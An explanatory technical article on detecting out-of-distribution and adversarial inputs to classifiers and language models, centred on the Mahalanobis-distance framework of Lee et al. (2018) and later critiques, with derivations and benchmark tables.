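# Detecting out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs to language models: the Lee et al. framework and its successors

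## Abnormal inputs, detectors and how they are measured

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising when an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different distribution than the model's training data. Suppose a classifier sorts a bank's messages into "lost card", "transfer" and "exchange rate". Given a message about the weather, it still picks one of the three, often with high probability. A detector runs beside the classifier and flags such messages, so that the system can decline to answer or hand them to a person. Adversarial inputs, which somebody has altered on purpose to make the model err, pose a related problem. Most researchers worked on one problem or the other until *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) proposed a single detector for both. The detector can be added to an already trained classifier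 without changing its weights. The paper's experiments used images, and other researchers have since applied the idea to text and language models.

### From input to softmax

A neural classifier works in layers. Each layer takes the vector of numbers from the layer below, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights and applies a simple nonlinear function, very often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector that a layer computes for an input is the input's *features* at that layer. Write $f(x)$ for the features at the last layer but one. The final layer holds a weight vector $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$ for every class $c$, and computes one number per class, the *logit*:

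$$z_c = w_c^\top f(x) + b_c$$

The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k)}$$

Three properties of this formula cause trouble later. Only the differences between logits matter, so (5, 1, 1) and (9, 5, 5) both give the top class a probability of 96%. The exponential magnifies those differences, so doubling the first set to (10, 2, 2) raises that probability to 99.9%. The probabilities must also sum to one over the known classes, so the formula cannot assign any probability to "none of these".

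Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network can become arbitrarily confident as an input is scaled up. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually stays in one region, where the logits grow at different constant rates. The gap between the largest logit and the rest therefore widens without limit, and the softmax probability of one class approaches 100%. This happens in almost every direction, provided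 that no two classes have identical weights in that region.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues note that it does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded. Text classifiers are in a similar position because their words come from a fixed vocabulary. Something else must therefore cause much of the misplaced confidence seen in practice. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, tested the possible causes on image benchmarks and attributed more of the problem to overlapping features than to extrapolation to extreme inputs. Training encourages a network to keep the features that separate the known classes and discard the rest. An unfamiliar input usually activates those features weakly or in odd combinations, which lowers confidence. If it activates them in the ordinary way, the network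 has no information left to distinguish it from a familiar input.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, produced this failure on purpose. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats', because the training task had not required the network to distinguish the two. Even a detector that used the features directly did barely better than guessing.

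### Unfamiliar, attacked and merely misclassified inputs

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. The weather message is OOD for the bank's classifier. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data (such as a question about a kind of account that the bank does not offer), while far-OOD inputs plainly differ from it. An input can also be OOD because of its style or source while still belonging to one of the training classes, in which case the classifier may well label it correctly.

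An adversarial example starts out as an ordinary input that the classifier gets right. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, write the definition with a model $F$ and an ideal judge $F^*$:

$$F^*(x) = F(x) \neq F(x_{\text{adv}})$$

The last part is a list of constraints, and the altered text $x_{\text{adv}}$ must count as indistinguishable from the original under each one. The constraints are a proxy for whether a person would see no change in meaning, and they vary between attacks. TextFooler, a widely used word-substitution attack, requires the two texts to have a cosine similarity above 0.5 according to a separate sentence encoder. Meeting that threshold does not guarantee that a person would agree the meaning is unchanged.

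In an ordinary misclassification, the model gets a normal input wrong, one that is neither OOD nor adversarial, perhaps because the input is ambiguous. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated finding these errors and finding OOD inputs as separate tasks, although they used the same score for both. The 2024 survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues, *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also separates them. The distinction matters because a detector that flags every doubtful case will catch many misclassified normal inputs. Those flags may be useful, but they count as false alarms when the job is to find OOD inputs.

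Older papers use several other names for related tasks. Anomaly detection usually works without class labels, and open-set recognition asks a classifier to sort the known classes while rejecting unknown ones. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) criticize these fields for developing separately and borrowing little from one another. The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) describes the gap between open-set recognition and OOD detection as shrinking. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2025) write that some of the fields have merged or become inactive, leaving OOD detection and anomaly detection as the main challenges.

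### Language models and perplexity

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers build one in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns from a very large body of general, unlabeled text. In *fine-tuning*, it learns from a smaller set of examples for a particular job, such as sorting the bank's messages.

Encoder models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, learn during pretraining to predict hidden words from the context on both sides. An encoder computes a vector for each text, 768 numbers long in the common size of BERT, and a classifier needs only one more layer after it. This vector is the $f(x)$ above, so detectors designed for images transfer readily to text classifiers.

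Generative language models, such as the GPT series, learn to predict the next token from the ones before it, and they write by repeating that prediction. They have no short list of classes, but they do assign a probability to every token of a text. Perplexity condenses these probabilities into one number. For a text of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\Big)$$

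A model that gives every token in a text a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20 on that text, as if it were choosing among twenty equally likely tokens each time. If the four tokens of a short text have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the perplexity is 2.8. If an attacker then replaces the last word with a rare synonym of probability 1/1000, the perplexity rises to 11.2. Perplexity is therefore an obvious candidate for detecting attacks, and Yoo and colleagues use GPT-2 perplexity as one of the baselines for their own method. However, a single swap is harder to detect in a longer text, because perplexity averages over all the tokens. In a text of a hundred tokens, the same swap raises the perplexity by only about 6%, if the probabilities of the other tokens stay the same.

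### Scores, thresholds and two measures

A detector consists of a score $s(x)$ for how abnormal an input is and a threshold $\tau$; it flags the input when $s(x) > \tau$. Many papers instead use a confidence score, which is high for normal inputs, and flag inputs that score below the threshold. Negating the score converts one convention into the other. Setting the threshold requires only normal data, since $\tau$ can be chosen so that, say, 95% of held-out ID inputs pass.

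Choosing the threshold $\tau$ means deciding how many false alarms to tolerate, so researchers prefer to compare scores without fixing it. Moving $\tau$ from one extreme to the other traces the ROC curve, which plots the share of abnormal inputs flagged against the share of normal inputs flagged. The area under this curve, the AUROC, equals the probability that a random abnormal input scores as more abnormal than a random normal one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that swapping which group is labeled positive leaves the AUROC unchanged if the score's sign is also flipped.

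FPR95 is the percentage of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. An uninformative score has an FPR95 of 95%, not 50%, because it accepts OOD inputs at the same rate as ID inputs.

FPR95 stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", and it makes sense only if the *normal* input counts as the positive, as is customary in work on OOD images. Lee and colleagues follow this convention for their adversarial tests too, but they report the true negative rate at 95% true positive rate. This is the share of abnormal inputs caught, and it equals 100% minus FPR95. In one of their comparisons, a baseline score has a true negative rate of 32.5%, so its FPR95 is 67.5%. Work on adversarial text usually counts the attacked input as the positive instead. Yoo and colleagues, for example, set their threshold so that the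 false positive rate is 10%, which means that 10% of normal texts are flagged as attacks.

| What is being counted | Name when normal inputs are the positives | Name when attacked inputs are the positives |
|---|---|---|
| Normal inputs accepted | True positive rate (often fixed at 95%) | True negative rate (90% in Yoo and colleagues) |
| Normal inputs flagged | False negative rate (5%) | False positive rate (10%) |
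| Abnormal inputs flagged | True negative rate | True positive rate |
| Abnormal inputs accepted | False positive rate (FPR95) | False negative rate |

A true positive rate from Yoo and colleagues therefore measures the same thing as a true negative rate from Lee and colleagues, but under a threshold that tolerates twice as many false alarms. (The text paper's one-line definition of its true positive rate in fact describes precision, the share of flags that are right. Its fixed false positive rate and its ROC curve fit only the standard meaning.)

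None of these rates depends on how common abnormal inputs are, but in deployment the share of flags that are correct depends heavily on it. Suppose that 10,000 messages arrive and 1% of them are OOD. A detector that flags 5% of the normal messages and 90% of the OOD ones has an FPR95 of 10%, which would be a good result in most of the literature. It would flag 495 normal messages and 90 OOD ones, so only about 15% of its flags would be correct. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds, about 95% would be correct. For half the flags to be correct at the 1% rate without losing any catches, the detector would have to flag only about 0.9% of normal messages.

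For this reason Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which plots the share of flags that are right against the share of positives caught. Unlike the AUROC, the AUPR depends on the mix of normal and OOD inputs and on which of the two counts as positive. They trained a classifier on six subjects of Reuters news and held out two more as OOD. On this test, the same detector had an AUROC of 92%, an AUPR of 100% with normal stories as the positives, and an AUPR of 56% with OOD stories as the positives. Guessing would have given AUPRs of 95% and 4.5%, respectively.

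### Confidence scores from the logits

The simplest score was already there in the classifier's output. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP),

$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_c \, p(c \mid x)$$

and flag an input when it is low. Given 91% confidence on pure noise this sounds hopeless, but a detector needs only the *ranking* to be right. Real digits get higher confidence still, and so MSP separated digits from that noise with an AUROC of 90%. With simple text classifiers that predate BERT it reached 95% when the normal inputs were film reviews and the OOD inputs were product reviews. It fell to 75% when five unseen discussion topics had to stand out from fifteen known ones, and to 61% for a grammatical tagger that had learned from newspaper text and then met blog posts. Surveying later image benchmarks, Pearce and colleagues found AUROCs for softmax confidence between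 75% and 99%, and typical gains of only 1 to 5 points from methods that researchers had designed specially to capture uncertainty.

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, improved on MSP with a method called ODIN, which makes two changes. It first divides all logits by a temperature $T$:

$$S(x;T) = \max_c \frac{\exp(z_c/T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/T)}$$

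At $T = 1$ the softmax saturates, and a top logit that leads by 10 scores almost the same as one that leads by 20. At $T = 1000$ the exponentials are nearly linear, and the score ranks inputs by the average lead of the top logit over the others. The gains level off once $T$ passes about 100. ODIN then nudges the input in the direction that raises the score,

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

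and computes the score again on $\tilde{x}$. This is an adversarial attack run backwards. To a first approximation the nudge raises $\log S$ by $\varepsilon$ times the summed size of the gradient's entries, and since normal images tend to have larger gradients, their scores rise more. An image allows changes of a thousandth in each pixel. A word does not, so on text the second step would have to act on the vectors that represent the words.

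For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped pictures from another collection as OOD inputs, ODIN cut the FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. It helped much less on near-OOD inputs. Liang and colleagues trained networks on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a companion set to CIFAR-10, and used the remaining 20 as OOD inputs. Across three networks, MSP had an FPR95 of 80 to 84%, and ODIN had 78 to 81%.

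ODIN's test may also be unfair, because Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 images from the same OOD set on which they then tested. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) objects that this yields a separate $\varepsilon$ for every OOD set, and changes the search so that it needs no OOD data. Liang and colleagues had said that the choice of tuning images appeared not to matter. Lee and colleagues tried tuning ODIN on adversarial images instead. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, with photographs of house numbers as OOD, its FPR95 rose from 37.3% to 87.8%, worse than plain MSP's 79.7%. Adversarial images are an odd substitute for OOD ones, so this does not refute the original claim, but it shows that a bad setting can erase ODIN's whole advantage.

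The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, needs no tuning. It takes the denominator of the softmax by itself:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_k \exp(z_k/T)$$

with $T = 1$ in practice. High energy marks an input as abnormal. The link to MSP is a short piece of algebra. With $z_{\max}$ for the largest logit,

$$\log \text{MSP}(x) = E(x) + z_{\max}$$

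For normal inputs $z_{\max}$ tends to be high and $E$ low, so the two terms partly cancel and some of the signal is lost. Liu and colleagues show a normal photograph and an image of a house number to which one network gave softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. The logits differed in overall height, which the softmax removes.

Liu and colleagues also argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs. This seems too strong, because the standard training loss depends on the logits only through the softmax. Adding the same constant to every logit of an input shifts the energy by that amount but leaves the loss unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't tie the energy to a density, and the case for the score has to rest on measurements. The averages below, from the same paper, cover six OOD image sets and one type of network.

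| Score | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.0% | 90.9% | 80.4% | 75.5% |
| ODIN | 35.7% | 91.1% | 74.6% | 77.4% |
| Energy | 33.0% | 91.9% | 73.6% | 79.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the energy score lowers the FPR95 by 18 points and raises the AUROC by one. On the house numbers alone, it improves the FPR95 from 48.5% to 35.6% but worsens the AUROC from 91.9% to 91.0%, so a paper that reports only one of these measures can give a rather different impression from one that reports both. With the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, the energy score fails to flag nearly three quarters of the OOD images.

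Li and colleagues think that no refinement of these formulas will help much, because logits measure doubt about *which known label* fits, not doubt about whether any does. A normal photograph that shows two objects has an uncertain label, and logit scores separated such photographs from OOD ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. Across 14 image models trained on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, MSP, energy and two similar scores had an average FPR95 above 60%. In a text experiment, the classifier judged whether one sentence follows from another. The FPR95 was above 95% on SNLI and above 92% on QNLI, both used as OOD sets, while a random score would get 95%. SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, with sentences from a different source, so a user might prefer the model to answer. QNLI pairs questions with passages, so failing to detect its inputs is harder to excuse.

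Lee and colleagues' detector scores an input by the Mahalanobis distance from its features to the nearest class mean. When Liu and colleagues compared it with their own energy score on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector had an FPR95 of 54.0%, almost 20 points lower than the energy score's.

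## The 2018 framework: how the distance score works

MSP, ODIN and the energy score all use the classifier's logits. Lee and colleagues' detector instead uses the features $f(x)$ from one step earlier and measures how far they lie from the features of the training data. The argument for this distance comes from linear discriminant analysis, a classification method much older than deep learning.

### From Gaussian classes to a softmax

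A softmax classifier learns the probability of each class directly. A *generative* classifier takes a detour: it models how the features of each class are spread out, and then uses Bayes' rule to work out which class most probably produced a given input. Suppose that the features of class $c$ follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in many dimensions, with mean $\mu_c$. Suppose also that all classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the tied covariance. The density of class $c$ at an input's features is then

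$$p(f(x) \mid c) = K \exp\big(-\tfrac{1}{2} d_c^2(x)\big), \qquad d_c^2(x) = (f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The constant $K$ depends only on $\Sigma$, so it is the same for every class. The quantity $d_c^2(x)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the input to the mean of class $c$. If class $c$ makes up a share $\beta_c$ of the data, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\beta_c \exp\big(-\tfrac{1}{2} d_c^2(x)\big)}{\sum_k \beta_k \exp\big(-\tfrac{1}{2} d_k^2(x)\big)}$$

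Multiplying out the squared distance yields three terms:

$$d_c^2(x) = f(x)^\top \Sigma^{-1} f(x) \;-\; 2\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} f(x) \;+\; \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c$$

The term $f(x)^\top \Sigma^{-1} f(x)$ does not involve the class. It contributes the same factor to the numerator and to every part of the denominator, and so it cancels. What remains is exactly a softmax, with weights and offsets

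$$w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c, \qquad b_c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log \beta_c$$

The logits are linear in the features only because the covariance is tied across classes. If each class had its own covariance, the quadratic term would differ between classes and would not cancel.

Lee and colleagues then infer the converse. Because a trained network ends in a softmax of the same form, they suggest that its features "might also follow" Gaussian distributions with a tied covariance. The derivation doesn't prove this, since it only runs from the Gaussians to the softmax. Given any softmax weights $w_c$, one can pick any covariance $\Sigma$, set $\mu_c = \Sigma w_c$, choose the class shares to match the offsets, and obtain the same probabilities for every input. The supplement to the 2018 paper uses this method to build a second set of Gaussians with the same decision boundaries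 as the softmax. The classes also need not be Gaussian, because multiplying all the class densities by the same function of the features leaves the posterior unchanged, apart from constants that the class shares can absorb.

A softmax therefore constrains only the *ratios* between class densities. How abnormal an input is depends on how low its density is under all the classes, and the term that cancelled contains part of that information. The derivation is a reason to try Gaussians, but we can only tell whether they fit by examining the features.

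### Estimating the Gaussians and scoring an input

Fitting the model takes one pass over the training data, with no retraining. Lee and colleagues run each of the $N$ training inputs through the finished network, average the features of the $N_c$ inputs in each class, and pool the spread around those averages:

$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c)(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c)^\top$$

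Their confidence score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean:

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(f(x)-\hat\mu_c)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\hat\mu_c)$$

A high $M(x)$ marks an input as normal. Apart from a constant and a factor of two, $M(x)$ is the log density of the input under the class that fits it best. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) breaks the score down by direction, which shows that a deviation counts for more in directions where the training features vary little.

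Tying the covariance also has a practical benefit. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and the ResNet that Lee and colleagues use has 512 final features. A covariance matrix estimated from 500 images has no inverse in 512 dimensions, so computing a separate distance for each class would require a further fix. The pooled matrix is estimated from all 50,000 images. The detector needs to store only the hundred class means and one 512-by-512 matrix.

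### A worked example

In a simple example, a network has two features and two equally common classes, with means (0, 0) and (6, 0). The tied covariance is diag(4, 0.25), so both classes have a standard deviation of 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically.

| Point | Euclidean distance to nearest mean | Squared Mahalanobis distances to the two means | Top-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 2.25 and 2.25 | 0.5 |
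| (0, 2) | 2 | 16 and 25 | 0.989 |

The point (3, 0) lies halfway between the classes, so the softmax gives each a probability of 50%. If the Gaussians are right, the point is still ordinary, since about a third of each class lies at least this far from its own mean. The point (0, 2) is much more unusual, since only about one class member in 3,000 lies so far out, but the softmax assigns it to one class with a probability of 98.9%. MSP would therefore flag (3, 0) before (0, 2).

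Moving the strange point up to (0, 4) raises its squared distances to 64 and 73. The probability is still 0.989, because confidence depends on the difference between the distances, which is still 9. The size of the distances shows how abnormal the point is. Euclidean distance also ranks the two original points in the wrong order, because it weights vertical and horizontal steps equally. Two units up (four standard deviations) therefore counts as closer than three units sideways (one and a half).

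The same example shows why the softmax does not determine which Gaussians are right. By the formulas above, its weight vectors are (0, 0) and (1.5, 0) and its offsets are 0 and −4.5. Neither weight vector has a vertical component, so changing the vertical variance from 0.25 to 100 would leave every weight, offset and probability the same. But the squared distance of (0, 2) would drop from 16 to 0.04, and that point would then count as much more normal than (3, 0).

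### Do real features fit the model?

Lee and colleagues check their assumption by using the distance as a classifier. They give each test image the label of the nearest class mean and compare the accuracy with that of the softmax. ResNet and DenseNet are two common families of image networks, and the number after a network's name is its number of layers.

| Network and data | Softmax accuracy | Distance-based accuracy |
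|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 78.1% | 77.9% |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-100 | 77.6% | 74.0% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 68.7% | 63.3% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 75.7% | 73.5% |

On small image sets, the distance-based classifier is usually about as accurate as softmax, which is surprising because it was not trained as a classifier. The main text of the 2018 paper concludes that it does not sacrifice accuracy. That overstates the results for DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and for ImageNet, where the supplement acknowledges that softmax is more accurate on both networks tested. The supplement adds that the gap shrinks as networks improve, but the evidence comes from only those two ImageNet networks.

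Accuracy is a weak test of the assumption that matters for detection, because a label depends only on which distance is smallest. In the two-feature example, changing the vertical variance from 0.25 to 100 leaves every label the same but greatly changes which points count as abnormal.

Later work tested the fit more directly and often found it poor. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, call the tied covariance "implausible". A softmax compares features with class weights by inner products, so the angle of the feature vector largely decides the label, and each class tends to stretch outward from the origin in its own direction. A single shared covariance cannot describe classes that stretch in different directions. Kamoi and Kobayashi then discarded the class labels, fitted one Gaussian to all the training features, and measured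 the distance to its mean. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and the house-number photographs of the SVHN collection as OOD inputs, this version and the original both had an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 89.3% for Euclidean distance. On this pair, the covariance evidently improves detection but the class means do not, so the score's success owes little to the softmax argument that led to it. Kamoi and Kobayashi attribute the success to directions in which the training features hardly vary.

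Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, compared the covariances of all 1,000 ImageNet classes in the features of a vision transformer. Estimates from finite samples would differ somewhat even if the true covariances were identical, so they simulated the differences expected in that case and found that the observed ones were systematically larger. They still credit tying the covariances with preventing overfitting, and propose a compromise in which each class has its own covariance but the estimate draws on the others.

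The distance score can perform much worse when a model's features don't fit the Gaussian assumption. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared two ImageNet models that classify about equally well, using OOD images from NINCO, a dataset whose makers had removed images belonging to ImageNet classes. The score's FPR95 was 31.3% on the first model and 58.2% on the second. The first model's features roughly fit the Gaussian assumption. In the second, the classes differed much more in their variances, and the lengths of the feature vectors had far heavier tails than a Gaussian allows.

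The main problem was the length of the feature vectors. An input with a short feature vector received a small distance whether it was normal or not. Blank and single-color images tend to produce short vectors, so the detector could accept images that a person would easily reject. Müller and Hein therefore divide every feature vector by its length before estimating the means and covariance, and do the same with each test input. Over 44 ImageNet models and five OOD sets, the average FPR95 was 52.7% for MSP, 42.5% for the plain distance and 34.9% for the distance on normalized features. Normalization helped on 41 of the 44 models, and two of the three exceptions already had well-behaved features.

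The Gaussian model is a rough approximation, but it often works, and it works better when the features fit it more closely. *MahaVar* (2026) still starts from the same Gaussian classes and tied covariance.

### Algorithm 1: perturbation, layers and weights

The full detector of 2018 adds two things to the plain distance, a small change to the input and scores from earlier layers. Lee and colleagues combine them in what their paper labels Algorithm 1. Beforehand, they estimate class means $\hat\mu_{\ell,c}$ and a tied covariance $\hat\Sigma_\ell$ for every layer $\ell$ that they use. For a test image $x$, the procedure at each of those layers is:

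1. Compute the features $f_\ell(x)$ and find the class $\hat c$ whose mean is nearest.
2. Shift every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction reduces the distance to that mean:

$$\hat x = x - \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\Big(\nabla_x \,(f_\ell(x)-\hat\mu_{\ell,\hat c})^\top \hat\Sigma_\ell^{-1} (f_\ell(x)-\hat\mu_{\ell,\hat c})\Big)$$

3. Run the shifted image through the network and record the negative squared distance to the nearest mean, which may now belong to another class:

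$$M_\ell = \max_c \; -(f_\ell(\hat x)-\hat\mu_{\ell,c})^\top \hat\Sigma_\ell^{-1}(f_\ell(\hat x)-\hat\mu_{\ell,c})$$

The final score is the weighted sum $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell$.

The perturbation follows ODIN but uses the distance in place of the softmax score. It moves every image closer to some class, so it helps only if it moves normal images more than abnormal ones. Lee and colleagues report that the step widened the separation between the two groups in their experiments, but they offer no argument that it must.

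The layer scores use features from the end of every block, a group of layers that the network's design repeats. In an image network, each layer outputs a stack of grids, one per learned pattern, showing where in the image the pattern occurs. Averaging each grid to a single number keeps the covariance matrices manageable. The argument for using early layers is that they retain details of the image, such as its texture, which later layers may discard as irrelevant to the label. In a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, early blocks often separated OOD images better than the final features did. This was true for LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, and TinyImageNet, a collection of small versions of ImageNet photographs.

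The weights $\alpha_\ell$ come from logistic regression, a small classifier trained on the layer scores of images labeled normal or abnormal. It fits one weight per layer so that the weighted sum predicts the label. Layers that do not help should get weights near zero. Lee and colleagues choose $\varepsilon$ from eleven values between 0 and 0.2.

The plain distance requires only the training data, but fitting the weights or choosing $\varepsilon$ also requires examples of abnormal inputs. The perturbation makes the calculation slower, because each layer has its own perturbed image, and each image requires a gradient and another run through the network.

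### Results on out-of-distribution images

Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-100 on each of three image sets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) and tested every network on three OOD sets, for 18 combinations in total. They tuned the detectors on 1,000 validation images for each pair of ID and OOD sets. They report the effect of every component for one combination, a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the OOD set. The true negative rate is again 100% minus the FPR95.

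| Score | True negative rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Plain distance | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| Distance with perturbation | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| Distance with layer ensemble | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| Distance with both | 96.4% | 99.1% |

The plain distance detects many more house numbers than MSP does, but it is 32 points behind ODIN. Adding either component alone puts it ahead of ODIN, and adding both brings only a modest further gain. So most of the well-known result comes from the components that were tuned on OOD images. ODIN was also tuned on OOD images, so the comparison with it is fair, but the comparison with MSP is less fair because MSP has nothing to tune.

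With both additions, the distance detector beat ODIN in all 18 combinations. The margin was widest for networks trained on CIFAR-100. With LSUN as the OOD set, the ResNet's true negative rate rose from 45.6% for ODIN to 90.9%, and the DenseNet's from 41.2% to 91.4%. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN already detected 96.2% of the LSUN photographs, and the gain was one percentage point. The distance detector also held up better than MSP or ODIN when Lee and colleagues trained the network on few images or gave part of the training set random labels.

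Lee et al. also used the framework to detect adversarial images and for class-incremental learning, in which a classifier takes on a new class without retraining. To add a class, they compute its mean and update the shared covariance.

### How much of the result depended on OOD examples

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, nobody can collect a sample of all the strange inputs a system will meet, so they repeat the tests with different validation data. They keep the normal images but replace the abnormal ones with adversarial images made with FGSM (the fast gradient sign method), an attack that changes every pixel once by a fixed amount. Anyone with the classifier and its normal data can produce such images, so this version requires no OOD data. The table shows true negative rates for six of the 18 combinations.

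| Network, ID set and OOD set | MSP | ODIN, tuned on OOD images | Distance, tuned on OOD images | Distance, tuned on FGSM images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10, SVHN | 32.5% | 86.6% | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100, SVHN | 20.3% | 62.7% | 91.9% | 41.9% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | 20.4% | 49.2% | 90.9% | 70.3% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100, LSUN | 18.8% | 45.6% | 90.9% | 56.6% |
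| DenseNet, CIFAR-100, LSUN | 16.7% | 41.2% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| ResNet, SVHN, LSUN | 74.3% | 77.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The share of LSUN photographs that the detector misses rises from 9% to 43% for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, but does not change for the DenseNet trained on the same images. Someone without OOD data could not tell beforehand which result to expect.

Lee et al. say in the introduction that tuning without OOD data maintains the method's performance, and in the results section that the FGSM-tuned detector outperforms ODIN tuned on real OOD images. The второй claim holds for 15 of the 18 combinations. The three exceptions all have SVHN as the OOD set. The worst is the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, where the distance detects 41.9% of the SVHN images and ODIN detects 62.7%. When LSUN is the OOD set, the same network's FGSM-tuned detector has an AUPR of 70.3% with normal images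 as the positives, below plain MSP's 77.6%. Still, the FGSM-tuned distance has a higher true negative rate than MSP in every combination, often by a wide margin. It is a good detector, but its performance varies far more than that of the OOD-tuned version.

One might still hope that any real OOD images would do for tuning. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this with code based on the original implementation. They tuned the full detector on one OOD set and tested it on the others. These are the AUROCs for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100:

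| Tuned on | Tested on SVHN | Tested on TinyImageNet | Tested on LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.4% | 58.4% | 43.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 90.9% | 98.2% | 98.4% |
| LSUN | 92.5% | 98.0% | 98.2% |

After tuning on house numbers, the detector did worse than guessing on LSUN. More often than not, it ranked a photograph of a room or a street as *more* normal than a CIFAR-100 test image. Only $\varepsilon$ and the layer weights differed between rows; the network, its features and its Gaussians were the same. Lee and colleagues had suggested that learned weights protect the detector against unhelpful layers, but this depends on the validation images, because a layer that helps detect house numbers can be useless or misleading for other photographs.

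The collapse does not always occur. On the network trained on SVHN, every choice of tuning set gave an AUROC above 98%. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, tuning on SVHN still gave an AUROC of 98.4% on LSUN.

A detector tuned on TinyImageNet works almost perfectly on LSUN, and vice versa, probably because of artifacts from resizing the images. Lee and colleagues took both sets, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, from the code that accompanied ODIN. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) leaves these resized sets out of its benchmark because they contain obvious artifacts that make detection trivial. A detector could learn to spot the artifacts in one set and then find them in the other. This would also explain why early layers, which respond to fine texture, did so well on these two sets. No experiment here isolates the effect of the artifacts.

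Zhang and colleagues also object to the tuning itself, as one of the practices they say lead to overoptimistic results. In their benchmark, the OOD validation images come from classes absent from the OOD test sets. Under these rules, the ranking of the scores in the 2018 paper reverses. The figures are AUROCs, from a ResNet-18 on the two CIFAR sets and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near-OOD / far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD / far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD / far-OOD |
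|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% / 90.7% | 80.3% / 77.8% | 76.0% / 85.2% |
| Plain distance | 84.2% / 89.7% | 58.7% / 69.4% | 55.4% / 74.3% |
| Distance with layer ensemble | 60.4% / 73.9% | 46.3% / 66.0% | 49.7% / 67.5% |

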